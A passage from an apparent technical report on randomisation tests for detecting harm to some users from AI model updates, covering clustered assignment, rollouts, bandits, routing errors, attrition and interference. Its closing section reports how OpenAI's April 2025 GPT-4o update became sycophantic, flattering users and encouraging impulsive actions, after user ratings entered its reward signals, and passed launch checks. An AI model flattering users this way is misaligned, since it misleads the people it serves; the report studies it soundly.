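The developer has to know how likely each possible assignment was, and the test has to reshuffle users by the same rules that produced the real assignment. The examples so far mostly met this requirement easily because the developer chose users at random. Companies with real AI products often assign whole organisations, raise the new version's share day by day, or let an algorithm pick each user's model. The developer can adapt the test to many of these schemes, but not if nobody knows how likely each assignment was.

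### Randomisation tests and permutation tests

Many statisticians use "randomisation test" and "permutation test" interchangeably, but Zhang and Zhao (2022) argue in *What is a randomization test?* that the two differ. Randomisation is the physical act of assigning units by chance, while permutation is a step in the calculation. A randomisation test needs only the assignment scheme, which the developer knows because they wrote the code. A permutation test usually assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the outcomes would have been equally likely if the versions did not differ. It does not require an experiment, but the analyst has to defend that assumption.

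Randomisation tests and permutation tests coincide in the textbook case, where a random half of the units get the treatment and every permutation of the assignment is equally likely. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) argues that even Fisher's tea tasting can mislead as an example of a permutation test, because its logic comes from the random order of the cups. The difference matters when the analyst uses only some of the possible permutations. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) describes a p-value that is valid if the experimenter drew the assignment at random, but not in general if the analyst only assumes that the data are exchangeable.

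Zhang and Zhao use a trial at a Melbourne hospital to show how much the p-value can depend on reshuffling only what was randomised. Six wards stopped their weekend allied health services, one ward a month, in an order chosen at random from 720 possibilities. Reshuffling that order gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple difference in patients' log length of stay. Reshuffling the patients' wards or months of admission, which had not been randomised, gave 0.0000 to four decimal places.

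The wards had different specialties, so patients in different wards were not interchangeable. The tests that reshuffled wards also gave inconsistent results. One gave a 90% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.42 for the simple difference, but 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward. The randomisation test did find an effect once the statistic adjusted for ward (p = 0.004), so the analyst needed to improve the statistic rather than change the reshuffle.

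### What exchangeable assignment is needed for

An assignment scheme is exchangeable if swapping users' labels never changes the probability of an assignment. Tossing the same coin for every user is exchangeable, and so is drawing a fixed number of users at random. Giving the new version to half of subscribers and a tenth of free users is not exchangeable, because swapping a subscriber with a free user can change the probability.

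The basic theorem of Caughey and colleagues allows assignments to have any probabilities, provided the test uses those same probabilities. It does not need exchangeability, because its proof compares the test's statistic with the true statistic separately for each assignment. For example, some experimenters redraw the assignment until the two groups look similar, which statisticians call rerandomisation. The test is still valid if it discards the same unbalanced draws.

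The method for counting harmed users does require exchangeability. If subscribers are more likely to get the new version, the distribution of the rank statistic depends on whether subscribers hold the extreme ranks, and the filled-in scores can change which users hold those ranks.

| How the developer assigns versions | Exchangeable? | Bounded-null test | Counting harmed users |
|---|---|---|---|
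| Same coin for every user | Yes | Reshuffle users | Original method |
| Different share in each country | Only within a country | Reshuffle within countries | Su and Li's extension |
| Whole organisations at random | Only between organisations | Reshuffle organisations | Original method, but it counts organisations |
| Redraw until groups are balanced | Not in general | Discard the same draws | Original method does not apply |

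### Organisations assigned, users reshuffled

Business customers often want all their staff to have the same product. *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) mentions company policies that forbid different experiences within an organisation. According to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021), this is why experiments on enterprise products typically assign whole accounts or contracts to a version.

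If the developer assigns organisations but the test reshuffles individual users, the p-value will usually be too small. Colleagues do similar work and share the same IT department, so their scores tend to move together. As *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) notes, such correlation reduces the effective sample size. With m users in each organisation and a correlation of ρ between colleagues' scores, the real standard error is larger than the one the test assumes by a factor of

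√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 100 users per organisation and a correlation of 0.1, this is √10.9, or about 3.3. Ten thousand users then provide about as much information as 920 independent ones. A test for harm at the 5% level would come out positive about 31% of the time even if the update changed nothing.

The same mistake is easy to make with messages. If each user rates 20 answers and ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.3, reshuffling ratings instead of users makes the standard error 2.6 times too small.

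Reshuffling whole organisations fixes this. *Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) shows that replacing each cluster of users with its total score, divided by the average cluster size, makes the data equivalent to those of an ordinary randomised experiment on clusters. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) says that more elaborate analyses are rarely much more precise, and recommends always including an analysis that uses the cluster as the unit.

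In an organisation's total, colleagues' gains can offset one employee's loss. To test the bounded null, the developer could use each organisation's lowest score instead. If the update makes nobody worse off, no organisation's lowest score can fall, so evidence of a fall is evidence that the update harmed someone. The developer could also rank all the users together, calculate the Stephenson statistic as before, and move whole organisations in each reshuffle, which the basic theorem covers too.

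Having few organisations limits either form of the test, just as having few users does. With three organisations on each model version, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.05, however many people work at each one.

### Staged rollouts

Companies often give a new version to a few users first and raise the share if nothing breaks. Suppose 1,000 users arrive on day one and another 1,000 on day two. The update has no effect, but everyone is less satisfied on day two.

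| | Users on new version | Users on old version | Everyone's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 100 | 900 | 8 |
| Day two | 500 | 500 | 6 |
| Average score over both days | 6.33 | 7.29 | |

The new version appears to lower scores by 0.95 points because most of its users arrived on the bad day. Reshuffling all 2,000 users together gives a p-value of practically zero. Reshuffling within each day gives a p-value of 1, because users who arrived on the same day have the same score, so every reshuffle reproduces the gap of 0.95. To estimate the average effect, the developer can average the differences for the two days (both zero), weighting by the number of users.

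Engineers at Microsoft ran into this problem. In *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009), Crook, Frasca and colleagues warn that gradual rollouts make it easy to choose the worse version.

The trend can also come from a change in who visits. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site during one week. Frequent visitors tend to visit early in the week and prefer the new page, while infrequent visitors prefer the old one. With 10% of users on the new page all week, the experimenter correctly keeps the old page. If the share rises to 50% halfway through, the new page gets too many of the late, infrequent visitors, and the experimenter launches the worse page based on the pooled averages.

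Reshuffling within days assumes that the developer fixed the share of users given the new version each day in advance. In practice the share on day two often depends on the results of day one, so some reshuffles of day one would have led to a different share on day two. The developer can avoid this problem by testing only the users who arrived in the last stage, because their own results didn't affect their chance of getting the new version. But, as the blog points out, frequent users mostly arrived earlier, so the last stage contains few of them.

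### Algorithms that favour the better version

Some companies let an algorithm change the shares continuously, sending more users to whichever version seems to be doing better. These algorithms, called multi-armed bandits, aim to give fewer users the worse version during the test, but a time trend can make them do the opposite. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) reports a digital marketing experiment in which the running averages and the daily comparisons favoured different messages. From day 8 to day 14 the algorithm sent more traffic to the wrong message, which made its averages even more misleading. In the football simulation, a bandit usually picked the wrong page, and it got fewer sign-ups than an ordinary A/B test in 267 of 300 runs.

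A developer who has the algorithm's code can still test whether the two versions differ at all. The simplest way is to keep each user's recorded outcome fixed and run the algorithm again with new random draws. Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, offer a more general method that draws alternative assignments in other ways and weights each one using the algorithm's known probabilities. It can detect a difference even when the algorithm makes no random choices and rerunning it would only reproduce the original assignment. They assume that a user's outcome depends on that user's version and circumstances but not on what happened to earlier users.

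These tests are for the null hypothesis of no difference. Rerunning the algorithm is not in general a valid test of the bounded null. Caughey and colleagues' proof assumes that each assignment has the same probability under the true outcomes as under the filled-in ones. When earlier outcomes influence later assignments, filling in the wrong outcomes also gives the wrong probabilities.

The test can report harm when nobody is harmed. For example, suppose that each day a developer tosses a coin to assign a morning user to the old or new version. The evening user gets the same version if the morning user gives it a score of at least 4, and the other version otherwise. Morning users would give a score of 3 to the old version and 4 to the new one. Evening users would give a score of 1 to either.

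| Morning user's version | Morning score | Evening user's version | Evening score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | New (the rule keeps the winner) | 1 |
| Old | 3 | New (the rule drops the loser) | 1 |

Every evening user therefore gets the new version, however the coin lands. A test that keeps the recorded scores fixed doesn't reproduce this. When it moves a morning user who scored 4 to the old version, it leaves the score at 4, so the rule keeps the old version for the evening. Only about half of the evening users get the new version in the reshuffles, so it seems unlikely that all of these low scores would come from new-version users by chance. If the coin lands on each version ten times in 20 days, the difference in means has a p-value of about 0.001.

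A simple fix is to set aside a random tenth of users, assign them by a coin flip that the algorithm can't influence, and test only them. Alternatively, the developer can fix the share of users assigned to each version for each day, reshuffle the assignments within that day, and combine the days' p-values. Each day's p-value is valid whatever happened earlier, because the day's shares were set before its users arrived.

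An algorithm that ignores outcomes avoids this problem. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes biased-coin designs, which adjust each new user's chance of getting each version so that the users assigned to the two versions stay similar in characteristics such as age. These chances depend only on characteristics and earlier assignments, which the developer knows, so the test of the bounded null is valid if it redraws the assignments using the same biased-coin procedure.

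### When the user or the router chooses

Many AI products let users pick a model from a menu, or use a router that picks one for each prompt. Suppose the old and new models are equally good, hard prompts get an average rating of 3.0 and easy prompts 4.5, and the router sends every hard prompt to the new model and every easy prompt to the old one. The new model will appear 1.5 points worse.

The test needs some chance in the assignment, even though the developer knows the router's rule exactly. Rerunning the rule gives the same assignment every time, so the p-value is always 1. The developer can add chance by ignoring the router for a small random share of conversations and tossing a coin instead. Tossing once per conversation is safer than tossing once per prompt, because a user's later prompts depend on the earlier answers.

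Another solution is to randomise something the developer does control, such as by offering the new model in the menu to a random half of users. The test would then compare users who got the offer with those who didn't, whichever model they used. If the offer changes outcomes only through the model people use, it can harm somebody only if using the new model does, so rejecting the bounded null for the offer is evidence that the new model harms somebody. The same comparison works when a busy server falls back to the old model for users who should have had the new one. It is less sensitive, though, because if one user in ten takes up the offer, the average effect of the offer is a tenth of the average effect on those who do.

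If the developer did not randomise anything, the best remaining option is to match similar users and ask how wrong the matching could be. Su and Li do this for their counts of affected people, using statistician Paul Rosenbaum's method. The method assumes that, among matched users, one user's odds of being on the new version are at most Γ times another's.

Suppose the developer matches ten users who chose the new model with ten similar users who kept the old one, and the new-model user has the lower score in every pair. The p-value can be no higher than (Γ ÷ (1 + Γ))¹⁰:

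| Γ | Meaning | Highest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within a pair, the choice was as good as random | 0.001 |
| 2 | Hidden differences could double the odds | 0.017 |
| 3 | Hidden differences could triple the odds | 0.056 |

The evidence of harm remains if a hidden factor doubles the odds, but not if it triples them. The developer cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data. Heavy users are often quick to try a new model and may also be harder to please, so a value of 3 might be plausible.

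### A version that users were not supposed to get

Sometimes the developer's records of who got which version are wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error of this kind, one of three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

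About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Other users noticed nothing, and Anthropic found the resulting reports confusing and contradictory.

This was not an A/B test, and comparing the affected users with everyone else would not make it one, because the affected group would contain far too many heavy users. If each conversation had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone with 10 conversations would have an 8% chance of having at least one misrouted, and someone with 100 would have a 55% chance. Stickiness also means that messages in the same conversation go to the same server, so reshuffling single messages would repeat the mistake of reshuffling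 users within organisations.

If an A/B test had been running on Sonnet 4 at the time, the developer could still have made a valid comparison of users by the version they were assigned, because misrouted requests would not have affected the random assignment. But an error that hit both groups equally would not have shown up as a difference between them. An error on the new version's servers alone would have counted as harm from the update, even if the model itself was fine. To tell these cases apart, the developer has to log which server answered each request as well as the version each user was assigned.

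### Users missing from the data

Even if a developer assigns users perfectly, the comparison can be biased if some users are missing from the final dataset. A common warning sign is a sample ratio mismatch, which is a difference between the observed and expected split of users (Fabijan and colleagues, 2019, *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*). Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's A/B tests have one.

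In one of them, the news site MSN increased the number of rotating cards at the top of a page from 12 to 16. Some users engaged with the extra cards so much that a filter classified them as bots and deleted them from the data, which made engagement seem to fall. After Microsoft fixed this, the results showed that the new version had increased engagement.

Mismatches can arise at any stage. The code may sort users into the wrong groups, a page may redirect only one group, or the analyst may keep only users who saw something that exists in one version. An analyst testing a language model could easily make the last error, for instance by including only people who clicked a button that the update introduced.

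Microsoft checks the number of users on each version with a chi-square test before showing anyone the results, and treats a p-value below 0.0005 as a mismatch. The percentages alone are not enough. If a test is supposed to split users equally, 530 out of 1,000 on one version is unremarkable (p = 0.06), while 502,000 out of a million is a clear fault (p = 0.00006).

A test for harm to a few users can fail even when this check passes. Suppose 50,000 users get each version, and the update annoys 100 of those who get it so much that they leave before giving a rating. The dataset then has 49,900 users on the new version and 50,000 on the old. A gap at least that large arises by chance about three times in four, so the check passes even though the dataset is missing the users the developer was looking for.

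Li, Sheng and Yu (2025), in *Randomization Inference with Sample Attrition*, handle missing outcomes by using the highest p-value that any values of those outcomes could produce. With a rank statistic, the analyst can find this p-value directly. In a test for harm, this means ranking new-version users with missing scores above everyone else and old-version users with missing scores below everyone else. Li, Sheng and Yu prove that the p-value is valid for the bounded null as well as the sharp null, and they extend the method to quantiles of the effects. The method assumes that the developer drew a fixed number of users at random for the new version, so it does not cover the other assignment schemes described here.

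The price is a large loss of power. In the earlier eight-user example, new-version users scored 1, 2, 3 and 5, and old-version users scored 4, 6, 7 and 8. Suppose the user who would have scored 1 leaves without giving a score. A rank-sum test for harm gives these results:

| What the developer does | p-value |
|---|---|
| Has all eight scores | 0.029 |
| Drops the missing user | 0.057 |
| Assumes the worst, as Li and colleagues do | 0.243 |
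| Counts leaving as the lowest possible score | 0.029 |

In a large test, even a small share of missing scores can hide harm to a minority. If 1% of 50,000 old-version users have no score, in the worst case all 500 rank at the bottom, which would hide harm to 100 users on the new version. Li and colleagues can recover some power by assuming more about why outcomes are missing. One such assumption is that the new version never makes anyone more likely to drop out, which a developer worried about harm would rarely want to assume.

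Giving users who leave the lowest possible score avoids the problem, because every user then has an outcome. It also matches what the developer wants to know, since driving a user away is a form of harm. But it works only if the developer can tell users who left from users whose data was lost. If the new version's logging fails for some satisfied users, counting them as departures would record harm that never happened.

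## What if one user's version affects other users, or this week's version affects next week?

If users affect one another, a developer can assign versions at random and still miss a loss that every user suffers. Random assignment makes the two groups similar before the test starts, but it can't stop the new version from changing outcomes for people on the old one. Statisticians call this interference, and they call it carryover when the version used in one period changes outcomes in a later period.

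### Testing a mixture, launching to everyone

Suppose every user scores 8 on the old version. The new version uses more computing power for each answer, and both versions run on the same servers. The new version lowers its own users' scores by 1 point. It also slows the servers, which lowers old-version users' scores by 1 point.

| Users on the new version | New-version users' score | Old-version users' score |
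|---|---|---|
| None (before the test) | – | 8 |
| Half (during the test) | 7 | 7 |
| All (after launch) | 7 | – |

Both groups score 7 in the test, so the measured difference is zero, but launching the update leaves everybody a point worse off than before the test. A larger test would only measure that zero difference more precisely.

The test can also indicate harm when the update helps everyone. Suppose the new version is a smaller model whose answers are 1 point worse, but it frees enough capacity to speed up replies for all users, which raises every score by 2 points. New-version users then score 9 and old-version users score 10, though both groups scored 8 before the update.

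In the first case, the developer might notice that old-version users' scores fell from 8 to 7 when the test began. But as with staged rollouts, a fall over time can have other causes.

*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) describes the problem in terms of exposure, the part of everyone's assignments that affects a given user. In the server example, exposure is the user's own version and the share of all users who have the new one. That share is zero before the update and 100% after launch, but it stays at 50% in a test with equal groups.

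### Which effect is the bounded null about?

Earlier sections gave each user two potential outcomes. With interference, a user can have a different outcome for every way of assigning versions to everybody, and 20 users already allow more than a million ways. "The effect on this user" can then mean several things:

| Comparison | Effect in the server example |
|---|---|
| This user switches during the test and nobody else changes | 0 |
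| Half of the other users switch and this user stays on the old version | −1 |
| Everybody switches | −1 |

The claim that the update harms nobody is true for the comparison in the top row and false for the other two. The bounded null therefore has no definite meaning until the developer specifies which versions the other users have.

The null of no effect of any kind avoids this problem, because under it no user's outcome depends on anyone's version. Fisher's test of this null is valid without changes, but a rejection shows only that someone's version affected someone's outcome. In the server example the test would not reject the null, because everyone scores 7 and the p-value is 1.

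The ordinary test can also give false alarms about the top-row claim, that no user's own version makes them worse off. Suppose four users work in two pairs. A user scores 8 if their partner has the old version and 7 if their partner has the new one, and their own version makes no difference. The developer gives the new version to two of the four users, chosen at random.

| Who gets the new version | New-version scores | Old-version scores | p-value for harm |
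|---|---|---|---|
| Both members of one pair (2 of 6 assignments) | 7, 7 | 8, 8 | 1/6 |
| One member of each pair (4 of 6 assignments) | 8, 8 | 7, 7 | 1 |

When the null is true, a valid test gives a p-value of 1/6 at most one time in six, but here the test gives it one time in three. Knowing the assignment probabilities exactly does not fix this, because the test fills in the wrong scores for users whose partners change version.

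### Shared capacity and shared training data

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes how Netflix ran into the capacity problem when testing bitrate capping, which limits the data rate of a video stream. Capping had reduced congestion when Netflix deployed it widely, but an A/B test that capped only a fraction of the traffic on a very congested network showed no apparent reduction. Capped and uncapped streams share the network, so the uncapped ones can benefit too. AI services that share processors between versions could have the same problem, but the Netflix evidence concerns network traffic.

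Versions can also affect each other through training data. Many recommendation systems keep learning during a test, and both versions learn from all users' clicks. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

This example uses invented numbers to show how it arises in their model. Both versions start with a score of 5. Training on a full set of data from old-version users adds 4 points to either version's score, while training on a full set from new-version users adds only 2, perhaps because the new version tries fewer unfamiliar items.

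| Who gets which version | Old version's score | New version's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same version | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Half get each, and both train on all the data | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Half get each, and each trains only on its own data | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Whole countries get each, with no learning across countries assigned to different versions | 9 | 7 | −2 |

An ordinary A/B test misses the loss completely. Separating the data removes the mixing but leaves each version with half as much to learn from, so the test detects only half of the loss. Assigning each country to a single version gives the right answer if the system learns nothing about people in one country from people in another. In practice, tastes overlap between countries, so this condition may not hold. The estimate is also less precise, because there are far fewer countries than users.

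The field evidence comes from such a country-level test on a recommendation system with millions of users. The new version recommended more recently published content. In control countries whose users liked the same content as users in the treated countries, people also began to watch more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed. In treated countries, exposure to other treated countries made almost no difference. We would expect this pattern if data from the new version had leaked into the old one, but it is a correlation, and Brennan and colleagues say it is not fully rigorous evidence.

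Li, Wang and Wang (2025) cite this test in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. They find that whether such bias leads a company to pick the wrong algorithm depends on why the worse algorithm is worse.

Some algorithms explore too little. A "greedy" algorithm always recommends the item with the best average so far, so it may settle on a poor item and never discover a better one. When it runs alone, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of recommendations. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns which item is best from that algorithm's exploration, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm still incurs the losses from trying worse items, so the greedy one wins the test but does badly after launch, when it runs alone.

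If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly.

Li and colleagues suggest checking the result with a gradual rollout. If the average outcome over all users worsens as more of them get the apparent winner, it is probably the worse version. The developer would still have to rule out that the average worsened over time for other reasons.

Some language models learn from their users in the same way. Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses, and Jackson and colleagues report that it can release an improved version as often as every five hours. A week-long test could span more than 30 releases. Cursor tries to train each version almost entirely on responses to that version, which should limit mixing between versions. An effect of this feedback on A/B tests is plausible but not established.

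### Colleagues, decision-makers and memory

When people work together, someone on the new version might write a misleading summary in a shared document, and a colleague on the old version might rely on it. Assigning each team or organisation as a whole would keep most such effects within one version, but it would leave the developer with far fewer units to randomise.

Mata, Meyer and Page (2026), in *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions*, tested a chatbot that texted chemistry students at Georgia State University about three times a week. They expected students to share the chatbot with one another and checked whether this happened. They assigned students individually in one lecture section and by whole laboratory group in another. Any student in the control group who heard about the chatbot and asked for it could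 have it.

Nobody asked, under either scheme. In the next semester they assigned students individually in three more sections, and again nobody asked.

The control group may still have been affected. In an end-of-course survey of one section, 30% of the respondents with the chatbot (17 students) said they had shared its messages or information with classmates. Only five control students who responded knew the chatbot existed, and one of them reported receiving something from it. Other control students may have received its advice without knowing the source.

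Mata and colleagues then calculated whether this sharing was a reason to assign laboratory groups instead. The smallest average effect that they could reliably detect, in standard deviations, was:

| Assignment | Control students affected | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| By student | 0% | 0.13 |
| By student | 10% | 0.14 |
| By student | 30% | 0.19 |
| By laboratory group | 0% | 0.25 |

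They concluded that individual assignment was still better. The calculation counts an affected control student as having the chatbot, so sharing shrinks the measured difference without reversing it. An update that harms its users' colleagues in some other way would not fit this pattern.

A person who decides several cases can also carry effects from one case to another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) considers judges who see a computer's risk score for some defendants and not for others. A judge who sees scores more often may come to rely on them more.

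Suppose that when half of all cases have a score, a judge follows 50% of the recommendations they would otherwise disagree with, and that when every case has one, the judge follows 80%. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, the experiment would show an increase of 5 points, but scoring every case would raise the rate by 8. The bias can also go the other way, for example if judges start to ignore warnings when they see too many.

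Raji and Liu based their simulations on an experiment in Wisconsin in which one judge saw scores only for even-numbered cases. The original researchers had used a randomisation test to look for interference and found no significant evidence of it. But every reshuffle in that test kept the same share of cases with a score, so the test could not detect an effect that depends on the share. Raji and Liu's evidence comes from a model and simulated decisions, so it shows that such an effect is plausible but does not measure it in real decisions.

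The same could happen with a single user if the developer randomly assigns each conversation, rather than each user, to a version. Someone who sees the new version make obvious mistakes could come to distrust the old version's answers as well.

An assistant's memory could also carry one version's effects into another version's conversations within the same account. Suppose the new version wrongly saves a note that a user wants very short answers. If the old version handles the next conversation, it reads the same note and gives worse answers too. Assigning the user to one version for the whole test prevents this, although the note can still affect the following week's test.

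### Reshuffling only what the null covers

A developer can still run a valid test by narrowing the claim and using only outcomes that the claim allows them to fill in. Athey, Eckles and Imbens developed such tests in 2018, using what they called focal units. To test whether other people's versions affect a user at all, the developer would:

1. Pick a set of focal users without looking at the assignment or the outcomes.
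2. Keep each focal user's version as it was.
3. Reshuffle the versions of the remaining users, following the original assignment rules.
4. Compare the scores of focal users who have many contacts on the new version with those who have few, and repeat this for each reshuffle.

If other people's versions don't matter, the focal users' scores stay the same in every reshuffle, so the p-value is valid. With ten pairs like those in the earlier example, the developer could choose one member of each pair as the focal user. Focal users would score 7 if their partners got the new version and 8 otherwise.

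Statisticians call this a conditional randomisation test. It uses only the assignments that leave certain things unchanged. Basse, Feller and Toulis generalised it in 2019 so that the choice of focal units can depend on the assignment. For example, the developer can pick as focal units only people who were assigned the old version, but the reshuffles then have to allow for how those people were chosen.

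### Changing the share of colleagues on the new version

*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) extends this approach to a bounded null. In a saturation design, the developer randomly assigns each organisation a share of staff who will get the new version, then randomly picks the staff. The developer can then measure whether people on the old version do worse when more of their colleagues switch.

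Their example has five clusters of five units each. Here, the clusters are organisations and the units are employees. Three employees (60%) get the new version in each of organisations 1 and 2, one employee (20%) gets it in each of organisations 3 and 4, and nobody gets it in organisation 5.

The developer wants to test the claim that raising the share from 20% to 60% harms no employee who stays on the old version. Organisation 5 has neither share, so it plays no part. Redrawing the whole assignment would not work, because it could move an old-version employee to the new version, and the claim does not cover that employee's score there. Reshuffling the two shares among individual employees would not work either, because it could give colleagues in the same organisation different shares. The procedure is instead:

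1. In each of organisations 1 to 4, randomly choose two employees who are on the old version. The 60% organisations have only two such employees, so the developer takes two from the 20% organisations as well.
2. Average the two scores in each organisation.
3. Keep these averages and reassign the 60% and 20% labels among the four organisations. There are six ways to do this.
4. Count how many ways give a difference between the 60% and 20% organisations as low as the real one.

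The six ways are equally likely because two employees are chosen from every organisation. Each possible pair has a 1 in 10 chance of being chosen whether their organisation has the 60% or the 20% label, so knowing who was chosen gives no information about the label.

Suppose the averages are 5 and 6 in the 60% organisations and 7 and 8 in the 20% organisations. No other labelling gives a difference as low, so the p-value is 1/6.

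To test whether anyone loses more than c points, the developer adds c to the averages of the 60% organisations, as in the earlier test for the largest harm. With c = 1, the averages become 6, 7, 7 and 8. Two of the six possible assignments now give a difference as low as the real one, so the p-value rises to 2/6. This test is valid if the statistic is effect-increasing, by the same least-favourable argument as before.

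With only four organisations, the p-value can never be below 1/6, so a real test needs more. Liu and colleagues also describe a test of the claim that old-version users never do worse as the share rises, and this test covers several shares at once. It compares the real assignment with each alternative, using only people who would be on the old version in both, and doubles the p-value to guarantee validity.

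These tests assume that organisations don't affect one another, and that only the number of colleagues on the new version matters, not which colleagues they are. If one manager's version affects everybody, the test may reject because of that manager's version rather than the share of colleagues on the new version. The tests also concern people who stay on the old version, and nobody will be on it after launch. Liu and colleagues therefore extend their method to compare organisations where everyone has the new version with organisations where nobody does, which is closer to the launch decision.

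### Switching everyone back and forth

Assigning whole organisations to one version or the other does not help if they all share the same servers or training data. The developer can instead move everyone between the two versions at random times, which statisticians call a switchback experiment. Everyone has the same version at any moment, so the versions no longer compete for capacity, but the version used in one period can still affect results in the next, which is known as carryover.

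Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give a test that allows for carryover of limited length. Suppose a version's effects last at most two days after a switch. The developer would:

1. Divide the calendar into four-day blocks and toss a coin for each block to choose everyone's version.
2. Discard the first two days of each block, when the previous version might still matter.
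3. Compare the remaining days on the new version with those on the old.
4. Repeat the comparison for the other ways the coins could have landed.

Tossing a coin every day would be a poor choice because the test needs stretches of several days on one version, and four daily tosses all agree only one time in eight. But longer blocks mean fewer blocks, which limits the evidence. Five blocks can be assigned in 32 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/32. In Liu and Zhong's example of a ride-hailing company, 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks provide only 20 independent assignments.

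Liu and Zhong test whether every period's outcome would be the same with the new version used throughout as with the old. The bounded null can be tested in the same way. Each remaining day has only two relevant outcomes, one after two days on the new version and one after two days on the old, so the proof of Theorem 1 applies to days instead of users. If the update harms nobody, no day's average score can be lower with the new version, but the update can also harm a minority of users without lowering any day's average.

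The developer can also test the assumption about carryover. The first null hypothesis is that effects last no longer than one day, the second is that they last no longer than two days, and so on. The developer tests them in that order at the 5% level and stops at the first one it cannot reject. This needs no correction for multiple testing. If one hypothesis is true, all the later ones are too, so the developer can make a false rejection only by first rejecting the earliest true hypothesis, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The result is only a lower bound on how long effects last.

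An assistant that saves notes permanently may have no such limit. The developer could give each version its own copy of every user's notes, but users would still carry their habits and trust from one version to the next. Users who know that a better version is coming back tomorrow may also postpone their hardest tasks. Liu and Zhong offer a separate test for this anticipation.

A switchback also exposes every user to an update that might be harmful. No design is best for every kind of interference. Shekhar and Howard compared six designs by their worst-case performance, weighing bias, precision and cost. By this measure, user-level assignment was best for an advertising dataset, switchbacks for one recommendation dataset and cluster assignment for another. They simulated part of the interference and set the weights themselves, so these results are illustrations rather than general recommendations.

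### Switching once and never going back

Business customers may not accept being moved back and forth between versions. A developer could instead move each organisation to the new version in a randomly chosen week and leave it there. *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset* (Chen, 2026) studies what such a staggered rollout can show about the bounded null. The unit of analysis is now one organisation in one week.

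Chen assumes that an organisation's outcome in any week depends only on which version it has that week, not on how long it has had the new version or how soon it will get it. Each organisation then has two potential outcomes per week, and the developer can test the bounded null with any effect-increasing statistic, however the developer draws the switching weeks. Rejecting the null is evidence that the update harmed at least one organisation in at least one week.

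The number of possible switching weeks matters more than the length of the experiment. A single organisation needs at least 20 possible weeks before a test at the 5% level can reject the null hypothesis. Three organisations that each have three possible weeks allow 27 combinations, which is just enough.

For an AI product, the assumption about timing is doubtful because people take time to learn how to use a new model, and its memory of them grows. Chen proves that if only one part of the assumption holds, the worst-case p-value for comparing means before and after the switch is 1 for every dataset, so this comparison could never provide evidence of harm.

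Suppose an organisation switches to the new version in week 5 of 12, and its scores fall sharply. The test requires the score the organisation would have had in week 12 if it had switched in another week, such as week 8. If time since the switch doesn't affect scores, this is the recorded score for week 12. If it can affect them by any amount, the missing score could be anything. A sceptic can then suppose that the week 12 score would have been very low on the old version, and just as low after a switch in any week except week 5.

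This story is consistent with the data, and in it the new version never does worse than the old one, so the bounded null is true. Every other switching week would have produced a larger fall than the real one, so the p-value is 1. If outcomes can instead depend without limit on a switch that hasn't happened yet, the sceptic can tell a similar story about week 1.

The developer can rule out such stories by limiting how much a week's outcome can change with the switching date. Chen shows that this limit makes the test valid again, and applies the test to a study of eight children with autism whose parents learned a method for encouraging speech. The researchers had not chosen the starting times at random, but Chen treats them as random for illustration.

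If the time since the training began doesn't affect the results, we can be 95% confident that the training raised the share of observed intervals in which a child spoke by at least about 20 percentage points, for at least one child in at least one session. If time can change a session's result by up to 5 points, the test still rejects the claim that the training never helped, but this lower bound falls below 6 points.

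## Would such a test have caught the updates that went wrong?

A bounded-null test would probably not have caught the best-known failure, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because users enjoyed the fault and OpenAI measured what users liked. The test could have helped with some other updates, but usually only with more users or a better outcome measure.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

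OpenAI reports that the update not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

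| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

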